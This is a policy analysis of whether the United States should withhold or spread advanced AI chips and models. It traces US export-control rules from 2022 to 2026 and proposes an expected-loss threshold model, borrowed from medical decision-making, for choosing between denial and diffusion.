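# When to Withhold Advanced AI and When to Spread It: Indicators and Thresholds for National Strategy

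## The choice between withholding and spreading advanced AI

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialized chips, and a few companies, most of them in the United States or allied countries, control the hardest steps in making those chips. That gives the US government a say in who else can build and use the technology. It can withhold chips and AI models from rivals, as the nuclear powers have tried to do with bomb materials. Or it can spread them, much as American firms spread computers and telecoms equipment, so that other countries build on American products rather than Chinese ones.

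Denial means keeping advanced AI chips, computing power or models from a rival. Diffusion means spreading one's own chips, cloud services and models abroad, especially to partners. The better choice depends on unsettled questions: how large the American lead is and how long it will last, whether AI speeds up AI research, whether AI threatens nuclear deterrence, and how soon it becomes a cheap commodity.

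### What AI runs on

An AI model is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights as the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, the most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw images and can perform huge numbers of calculations very quickly. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

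AI developers' demand for computing power, usually called compute, has grown much faster than chips have improved. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Developers achieved this mostly by buying more chips.

Training produces a file of weights, and running the model on a new question is called inference. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs many copies at once, so most AI compute goes to inference rather than training. Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90% of its own AI workload. A country short of chips might therefore manage to train a good model but be unable to run it for its whole economy.

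Many developers rent compute from a cloud provider instead of owning data centers. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market. Customers of a finished model usually send requests over the internet through an API (application programming interface) and receive answers without access to the model's weights. A model offered only this way is closed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them.

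### Where a state can step in

A government can block or share access to advanced AI at several points: chips and the machines that make them, cloud computing, model weights, and the use of finished models over the internet. Chips are the easiest to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons: chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to hand over, thousands of them in one building draw so much electricity that they are hard to hide, inspectors can count them, and few firms can make them. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict because people can easily copy and share them.

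The legal tool for withholding AI is the export control, which requires a company to get a government license before it sends a listed item abroad or, in some cases, passes it to a foreigner at home. Export controls work best when something crosses a border, but in cloud computing the chip stays where it is and only the customer is abroad. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told a Senate committee, in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), that Chinese research groups could still legally rent cutting-edge American chips from Amazon or Microsoft. The rules are even less clear for the use of a finished model. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote use of software is not an export, but it abandoned that position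 in June 2026 when it required licenses for foreigners to use two models from the American developer Anthropic.

Weights are the hardest to take back, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. A closed model's capabilities can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it helps a follower catch up with the leader but is not enough by itself to overtake it.

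The controls also become less effective over time because AI gets cheaper to run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites two estimates of how fast this happens. Stanford University found that the cost of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, fell more than 280-fold in two years. The research group Epoch AI found annual declines of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. If these estimates are right, a chip shortage limits a rival most at the frontier and in very wide use, but does little to keep it from running what the leader could run two years earlier.

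### Denying China while supplying partners

A state can pursue denial and diffusion at the same time because they apply to different countries. For example, it can refuse to sell chips to China while selling them to Japan. When a partner builds its data centers with American chips, Chinese suppliers also lose a potential customer. The choice is harder for countries that a state wants as customers but does not fully trust.

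Chips sold to such countries can leak to others, and so can the models that run on them. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy 2024), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper based on dozens of interviews, describes several concerns about the Gulf states. A host government with physical access to a data center could more easily steal model weights. Chinese spies would be able to work more easily in the Gulf than in the United States or its closest allies. In an extreme case, the host could seize the data center, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Seizure seems a remote possibility, and it would be worthwhile only if AI turns out to be as valuable as the most optimistic forecasts suggest. Theft is a more ordinary risk, and Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014–2015.

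Strict rules, on the other hand, drive partners away. Saudi Arabia, facing limits on its purchases of American chips, put $400 million into the Chinese AI company Zhipu and expanded its joint ventures with other Chinese firms. The form of a rule can also offend partners. One industry source told Winter-Levy that a cap on the number of chips each country may buy would become a "trustometer", a public ranking of how much Washington trusts each country.

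Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, think this drawback now outweighs any benefit, and their main example is the June 2026 order. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for all customers (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls by the end of the month, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, a Chinese lab had released an open-weight model and advertised it as something no border could cut off. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, to about 61% of usage among the top models in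 2026.

This is decent evidence that customers have alternatives, but weaker evidence that American controls pushed customers toward them. Competitive models take time to train, so the June order changed how the alternatives were marketed, not the models themselves, and developers may well have picked Chinese models because they are cheap. Still, a government that can lose access to a service without warning has a good reason to keep a substitute ready.

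### Weapon or electricity

How much these costs matter depends on what sort of technology AI is. One view treats advanced AI as a weapon that gives the first state to have it a decisive and lasting advantage over others. The best-known statement of this view is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper warns above all that AI systems will take over AI research, and that the first state to achieve this will pull so far ahead that no other can resist it. Its remedies are drawn from nuclear strategy. States would deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, and would guard chips and model weights as they guard fissile material. These nonproliferation measures are aimed chiefly at terrorists and rogue actors. For a great power like China, the paper relies mostly on deterrence, so treating AI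 as a weapon does not necessarily mean banning all sales to a rival.

If AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or computing, advantage comes from using it widely over decades. Ding separates a country's capacity to invent from its capacity to adopt, meaning to spread an invention through its own economy. He calls this spread "diffusion," but he doesn't mean exports. Analysts who looked only at invention overrated the Soviet Union, and Ding thinks they have made the same mistake about China. He sorted the measures in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into the two kinds and found that China ranked on average about 14th in the world for invention and 47th for adoption, while the United States ranked 12th and 27th. These figures predate ChatGPT and don't show where the two countries stand today, but measuring invention and adoption separately still makes sense.

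Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and then firms have to reorganize around it, and that each step can go only so fast. Electric power brought few measurable productivity gains for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours.

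In CSIS's interview *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Ding advises Washington on export policy to concentrate on "running fast" instead of restricting China's access. But someone could accept all of Ding's historical argument and still want to ration China's compute. If wide use is what counts, and it takes an enormous amount of inference, then a shortage of chips slows adoption as well as invention.

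Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection, that denial won't hold because the know-how is already widespread and the cost of training is trivial for a large state. They add that a country that relies on keeping AI scarce will have few other defenses when a model leaks. In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue that nuclear nonproliferation was enforceable because uranium is a physical bottleneck and that AI has no equivalent. Chips look rather like one, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept chip controls as a "modest intervention" to protect a lead in innovation. But they deny that such controls keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, since publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise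 puts open-weight models only several months behind.

Neither version of the general-purpose view settles what AI will do in a war, however well the comparison with electricity describes economic growth. Ding told the senators that his argument applies less to military power, where being first may rightly matter more. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for the slow reorganization that delays AI's economic benefits.

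*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony from a vice president of the research organization RAND, describes two ways advanced AI could change military power. One is a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at breaking into enemy networks that its owner could win with a single cyber strike. The other is a gradual shift in the military balance as armed forces adopt AI at scale. A lead of a few months could be decisive with a wonder weapon but would matter much less in a contest over which army retrains faster.

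### Three camps in Washington

Winter-Levy sorts the people who shape American policy into three groups and admits that the sorting is crude. One group, the supporters of control, wants to share the best AI only with the English-speaking intelligence allies, important supply-chain countries such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps some other advanced democracies. India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates would be excluded, so this policy goes well beyond denying AI to China. Many national security officials favor it, as do some people worried about AI safety, who expect a race among four or five powers to be harder to slow than a race between two.

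Supporters of diffusion include much of the technology industry and analysts who expect AI to transform the world slowly. They want American products entrenched abroad before Chinese ones arrive, because customers who have settled on one cloud provider find it expensive to switch. They often cite Britain, which banned exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution and, they argue, mainly shrank its own market. Some will tolerate limited controls on chips, but almost none will accept controls on software.

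Between these two are the supporters of leverage, who would sell chips in exchange for concessions. Some would ask only for conditions related to AI, such as guarded data centers, checks on who rents them and registries to track chips. Others would ask for anything the US government wants, from dropping the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to votes at the United Nations. Winter-Levy thought that the Biden administration was drifting toward this approach. It works only if officials know how much they can ask for. If they ask too little, they give away a strategic technology for minor favors, and if they ask too much, the customer goes to China. Negotiating also takes time. G42, an Emirati company, reportedly got rid of its Chinese holdings and Huawei equipment to win a deal with Microsoft, and the licenses were still slow to come.

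Winter-Levy finds that a disagreement about timing underlies the dispute between control and diffusion. People who expect astonishing breakthroughs within a few years think almost any delay to a rival is worthwhile, while those who expect decades of gradual change question what a delay would achieve.

### Four indicators

Nobody can observe the future directly, but four quantities bear on which picture is true, and governments can at least try to measure them.

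- The lead matters because denial can only protect an advantage that exists, and only for as long as a follower needs to catch up.
- Research feedback, the process by which AI systems speed up the research that produces better ones, matters because it could turn a gap of a few months into one that keeps widening.
- Military effect matters because a system that let one state disarm another, above all by finding the nuclear weapons meant to survive a first attack, would justify costs that no commercial advantage could.
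- Commoditization, the process by which a technology becomes available from many suppliers at a low price, matters because refusing to sell what a rival can easily get elsewhere costs the seller a customer and the rival almost nothing.

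## How US chip export policy changed from 2022 to 2026

The first American controls on AI chips rested on a view about how large the US lead should be, though nobody in government quantified it. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but should now seek "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, published the first rules three weeks later, on October 7, before ChatGPT's release.

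Sullivan's aim makes the policy hard to check against evidence. If a larger lead is always better, no measurement of the lead can give officials a reason to relax the controls.

### Moving the line, 2022–2024

The October 2022 rules required a license to sell China the most powerful chips and the machines for making them, and officials would normally refuse one. BIS gave mainly military reasons, saying China could use the chips to design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military planning. It also said China could use them to monitor its own citizens.

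The rules covered chips that calculated fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. They included the second criterion because a training cluster works only if its chips can share results quickly. The A100, from the American chip designer Nvidia, just met both criteria. Nvidia cut the chip's data transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second and continued selling to China with this version, the A800.

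The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. It now relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, then its best chip, scores about 15,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,400 and again fell outside the rule. The H20 calculates slowly but has faster memory than the H100, so it is better at inference than its score suggests. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and on more chipmaking equipment, to limit China's ability to make advanced chips itself.

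The 2023 revision at least responded to something officials could see, a product that got around the previous rule. But BIS was only keeping the existing policy working and did not have to ask whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### A licensing system for the whole world

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls far beyond China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* required a license by default to export advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies were exempt from most limits. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained barred. Every other country, from India and the Gulf states to Poland and Switzerland, was capped at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per customer per year did not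 count toward the cap.

Big cloud companies could avoid the country caps by qualifying as trusted operators. To qualify, an American operator had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The rule also covered model weights for the first time. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, these controls applied to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models remained uncontrolled.

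BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving the best models and large chip clusters to countries and companies that accepted security conditions, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In the Washington debate's terms, this was a leverage policy built around denial.

Most companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, starting a Gulf tour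 on which he promoted chip deals.

Officials cited no indicator that had moved in those four months, and the rule's main provisions had never applied, so it had no results to judge. They did have evidence that the rule had done diplomatic harm. Winter-Levy's source had warned that country caps would become a public ranking of trust, and the countries in the middle tier read them that way. Diplomatic harm is a legitimate reason to change a policy, but it doesn't help determine whether AI is more like a weapon or more like electricity.

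### The H20, stopped and sold again

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, citing a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on inventory and supply orders it could no longer use.

Of all the steps in this record, this is perhaps the one most likely to have followed an indicator. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones by working through problems at length before answering. Such models use a lot of inference, which the H20 does well. Members of Congress made this argument for restricting the chip. But officials did not give it as their reason, and the tariff war with China also peaked in April.

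Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments of the same chip, the H20, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip" in that summer's trade talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked their removal to a deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been lobbying for the change and had met Trump days before.

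Lutnick also gave a strategic reason. He wanted to sell Chinese developers enough American hardware to make them dependent on it, while withholding the better chips. This is an argument about commoditization because it assumes that China would otherwise build up a rival supplier, but he published no estimate of how close China was to doing so.

In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Critics objected that a payment does not make a dangerous export safer. They also pointed out that the export control statute forbids the government from charging a fee for license applications.

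### Exporting the American "stack"

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, about a week after the H20's return. The plan called for exporting American AI to allies and partners and denying adversaries advanced compute. To further restrict adversaries' access, it suggested building location checks into chips and controlling more of the parts that go into chipmaking machines.

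An executive order of the same day created a program for the export half. Groups of companies would propose complete packages (chips, data centers, models, security and applications), and the government would support the ones it chose with loans and diplomacy. The stated purpose was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Formally, the policy was still to supply partners and deny China, but the government would now promote exports instead of capping them as the Diffusion Rule had. The H20 decision had already blurred the distinction between partners and China, because Lutnick's argument for getting customers hooked on American hardware now applied to China too.

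### Half as many as at home

The next easing was much larger. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) dates it from Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, after which Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if it paid 25% of the proceeds to the United States. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. Nvidia's newest line, Blackwell, stayed off limits.

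Officials reportedly reasoned that the Chinese company Huawei already sold systems of comparable performance. A measurement of this would count as an indicator driving the decision, but officials released none, and the decision came after the summit. In the same month, Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and Nvidia had lobbied against it.

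BIS turned the announcement into a regulation in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is under 21,000, its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second and it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The seller has to certify several things:

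- Buyers in China and Macau will together receive at most 50% as many units as the seller ships to American customers for use at home.
- The exports will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, so that unauthorized parties cannot use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will check the chips' performance before they leave.

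The testing requirement also brings chips from Taiwanese factories onto American soil, where the government can collect its 25% as a tariff.

BIS said the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The 50% cap is a weak way to protect the American lead because it compares sales of only one product and doesn't tighten when American customers move on to Blackwell. A cap on the compute ratio would have to count all the computing power each country has, including Chinese chips. BIS also didn't explain why one half is safer than a third or a tenth.

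Oddly, the rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. A Chinese firm might therefore get a license to put H200s in Shanghai, but its Malaysian subsidiary would probably be refused one.

### Beijing discourages the buyers

The Chinese government resisted becoming dependent on Nvidia's chips. On July 31, 2025, two weeks after the H20's return, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, including ways to track it or turn it off remotely. Nvidia denied that any existed. Officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, and in September they told large firms to stop ordering another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In January 2026, as BIS was publishing the H200 rule, Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter China. Beijing later let some companies buy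 it on conditions.

By July 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that "very few" had shipped, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China were no longer trivial by its third fiscal quarter, which ended in late October. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, that quarter. This was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia announced for the quarter. On November 17, the company told analysts that it had again stopped shipping Hopper chips to China and that its forecast included none.

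### The case for selling and the case against

Huang made the case for exports in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate in December. He wants the world's AI infrastructure to run on American technology, with Americans getting the best chips first and more of them than anyone else. The administration adds that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market, where it can earn the money and attract the programmers it needs to compete abroad. Officials also point to the 25% payment and note that the chips on offer are a generation or more behind.

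Critics in both parties argue that China is short of compute, so every American chip it buys helps it train and run models that its armed forces can use. They doubt that China would stay dependent on American chips, since Beijing has made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal and will buy from the US only until it can make enough of its own.

The two sides partly disagree about displacement. If Chinese companies buy H200s in place of Huawei chips, the sales cost Huawei revenue and add little to China's total compute. If they want more compute than all their suppliers can provide, they will buy both, and the sales will add to the total. The second case seems more likely while Chinese chip production remains limited, which favors the critics. Beijing has also steered companies away from the American chips, which counts against Lutnick's theory because it shows that the government foresaw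 the dependence. Beijing's conduct is somewhat reassuring about the risk, though, because few chips moved for most of a year and the permission to sell therefore added very little to China's compute.

### Renting as well as buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent one in another country. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Ding described this kind of renting to senators in 2023.

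The new rule took effect on November 19. It is an "interim final rule," so it binds companies at once while BIS takes comments until January 19, 2027. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data center that supplies a "significant volume" of compute to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under an arms embargo. (The text refers throughout to "Super Intelligence" because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence.")

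"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H200s. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so around 330 of them reach the threshold. The number of chips needed will keep falling as chips improve unless BIS revises the threshold.

That is small beside the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that leading developers use, but not negligible. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, its 2024 model, on 2,048 chips that calculate as fast as the H200. A customer with 760 H200s could in principle repeat that run in about five months. The line would therefore slow a Chinese developer training a 2024-quality model abroad, and make training a 2026 frontier model there impractical without a license.

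BIS tried to anticipate the obvious ways around the rule. Data centers that work together over a network count as one, Morrison Foerster explains, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading chips across buildings. An operator who takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive also needs a license. Operators who already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which it considers harmless to security. Officials will review applications case by case, so operators may still obtain a license.

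One gap in the export controls is that Chinese companies may still build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. American companies' own operations in those countries are exempt if the seller files reports. Chip designers in restricted countries will find it harder to get foreign factories to make advanced chips for them. The rule also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights, five months after Commerce used licenses to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

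BIS gave familiar reasons for the rule, such as the use of rented compute to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It called the rule a logical extension of the limits on physical shipments, and it is, since a model trained on rented chips is as useful as one trained on purchased chips. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the H200 policy. If licensed Hopper chips sold for around $30,000 each, which is only a guess, then $2.4 billion in sales amounted to roughly 80,000 chips. By that estimate, the government had licensed direct sales in a single quarter of about a hundred times the compute that now requires a license for remote use.

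### Why November

The remote-access gap was years old, and in January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to address it. The rule came out within days of a scandal at Nvidia. Huang had resigned as chief executive amid questions about security and the company's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm suspected of diverting chips to China. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, counts the rule among the scandal's repercussions and calls it good and overdue.

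The scandal probably determined when the rule on remote access came out and perhaps how strict it was, but lawyers had been expecting such a rule for some time, and it would have taken more than a few days to draft. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Agencies seldom publicize that someone else wrote their rules, and Commerce was then facing accusations of lax enforcement.

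The effects were quick. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks froze loans for data centers with Chinese tenants.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, eleven days after he left. Trump had pressed for his return, and *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board. Many lawmakers were furious. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the Megaspeed affair "just the tip of the iceberg" (BNN Bloomberg, *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access*, 2026). *US politicians push stricter chip curbs on China amid Jensen Huang's return* (2026), published by China's state-backed Global Times, presented the security concerns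 as an excuse for holding China back.

Nvidia has since moved closer to its critics' position. On November 30 it announced that companies renting out its chips would have to verify their users' identities and locations, and it promised to support congressional limits on chip transfers, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had obeyed the law. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to know "why our government let him" put profits ahead of security, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily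 on December 17.

Democrats will control the next Congress and are likely to tighten the controls, while the White House wants steady relations with Beijing, according to analysts cited in *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act is still pending, as is the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. A statute would be harder to trade away in a negotiation than a BIS rule, which the administration can withdraw as quickly as it withdrew the H20 ban.

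## What a threshold is and how to set one

American chip rules contain many exact numbers, but none marks the point at which denial becomes the better policy. To find that point, a government has to judge how likely the weapon picture is to be correct, what it would lose by being wrong in either direction, and how well denial works. Doctors face much the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill, and their rule also applies to chips and models.

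### Indicators, thresholds, triggers and regulatory lines

An indicator is a quantity officials can observe that helps them judge which picture is true, such as how much faster a leading lab does research when it uses its own AI systems. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which the better policy changes. Suppose, for illustration, that denial becomes the better policy once AI makes research five times faster. The government might then set its trigger, the value at which it acts, at three times, because new controls take a while to write and longer to have an effect.

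A regulatory line, by contrast, determines which goods a rule covers. For example, the performance limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's H200 rule specify which chips it covers, but they don't help anyone decide whether China should have those chips.

Regulatory thresholds also go out of date. A review published by the Bureau of Industry and Security found that widely available computers had exceeded the limits the United States set on computer exports in 1995. Thresholds based on training compute have a similar problem, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), because better data and algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Building on the Basics*, a study of the supercomputer controls of the 1990s, sensibly asked which computers the government could still control and which ones national security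 required before suggesting levels.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) addresses a related problem for AI companies. Risk is what matters, but it is very hard to estimate, and training compute, which is easy to measure, is a poor guide to it. The paper recommends that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which AI capabilities would push risk above that level, and then watch mainly for those capabilities. A government could likewise find the probability at which withholding AI becomes worthwhile and translate it into a reading on an indicator.

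### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the weapon picture is true and L the loss if a rival gets the technology in that case. Denial averts a share e of that loss. If the general-purpose picture is true instead, denial achieves nothing and costs C in lost sales, lost influence and annoyed partners. That gives four possible losses:

| | Weapon picture true | General-purpose picture true |
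|---|---|---|
| Supply the rival | L | 0 |
| Deny the rival | (1 − e)L | C |

Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, weights each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best total. Here that means the smallest expected loss. Supplying the rival has an expected loss of pL. Denial has an expected loss of p(1 − e)L + (1 − p)C. Denial is therefore better when peL is greater than (1 − p)C, or

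p > C / (C + eL).

Suppose C is 10 and L is 90, measured in the same unit. If denial works perfectly (e = 1), the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. At that probability, supplying the rival has an expected loss of 0.1 × 90 = 9, and denial has the same expected loss, 0.9 × 10 = 9. If denial averts only a quarter of the loss (e = 0.25), the threshold rises to 10/32.5, or about 31%.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives the medical version, which goes back to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. In it, C is the harm of treating a healthy patient and eL is the benefit of treating a sick one. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) applies this version to suspected ovarian cancer. It sets the harm of needless surgery at 5 and the benefit of catching a cancer at 80, so surgeons should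 operate once the probability of cancer reaches 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

The table's assumption that C falls in only one column is doubtful for chips. Nvidia loses a sale whether or not AI turns out to be a weapon, so a government probably incurs C in both. Djulbegovic and colleagues give a threshold for treatments that harm sick and healthy patients alike, which for denial becomes p > C/(eL).

| Share of the loss that denial averts (e) | Threshold if C arises only under the general-purpose picture | Threshold if C arises under both |
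|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 53% | Denial never pays |

The two versions differ substantially only when denial works badly. If denial averts only a tenth of a loss of 90, it prevents a loss of 9 but causes a loss of 10, so it is a mistake even for a government that is certain AI is a weapon. Officials should subtract C from the loss averted before they use the basic rule, so that it gives the same answer.

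L must be the loss assuming that the weapon picture is true. An official who instead estimates "the expected harm from selling these chips" has already allowed for the chance that AI is not a weapon. Multiplying that estimate by p would count the chance twice and make the danger look much too small. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about this kind of double counting in medicine.

Anything that changes e moves the threshold, even if nobody learns anything new about AI. For example, a new smuggling route or a good Chinese chip would raise the threshold. The threshold also depends on values. An official who cares twice as much about harm to allies and companies would set C at 20, which would raise the threshold under perfect denial from 10% to 18%. So two officials can agree on every fact, including the size of the costs, and still want different policies.

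We can also use the rule in reverse, to infer from a threshold how someone weighs the two kinds of error. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* notes that a doctor who treats at a 5% risk considers a missed disease 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. By the same arithmetic, a government that waits to deny access until the weapon picture is more likely than not considers needless denial as bad as failing to deny a weapon, a ratio few officials would defend.

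### How evidence moves the probability

Bayes' rule gives the new probability after an observation. Imagine 1,000 situations in which officials correctly start with p at 5%, so that AI is a weapon in 50 and a general-purpose technology in 950. Suppose a sudden jump in the speed of AI research would occur in 80% of the weapon cases and 20% of the others, making it four times as likely under the weapon picture. Officials would then see the jump in 40 weapon cases and 190 general-purpose cases. Weapon cases are 40 of those 230, so seeing the jump raises p to about 17%.

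That is enough to justify denial if denial works perfectly, since the threshold is then 10%, but not if denial averts only a quarter of the loss, which raises the threshold to 31%. Two governments should therefore respond differently to the same news if denial would work much better for one than for the other.

The absence of a jump is also evidence. The jump would be absent in 10 weapon cases and 760 general-purpose cases, so p would fall to about 1.3%. A government that raises its estimate after every alarming result but never lowers it after a quiet year isn't following Bayes' rule.

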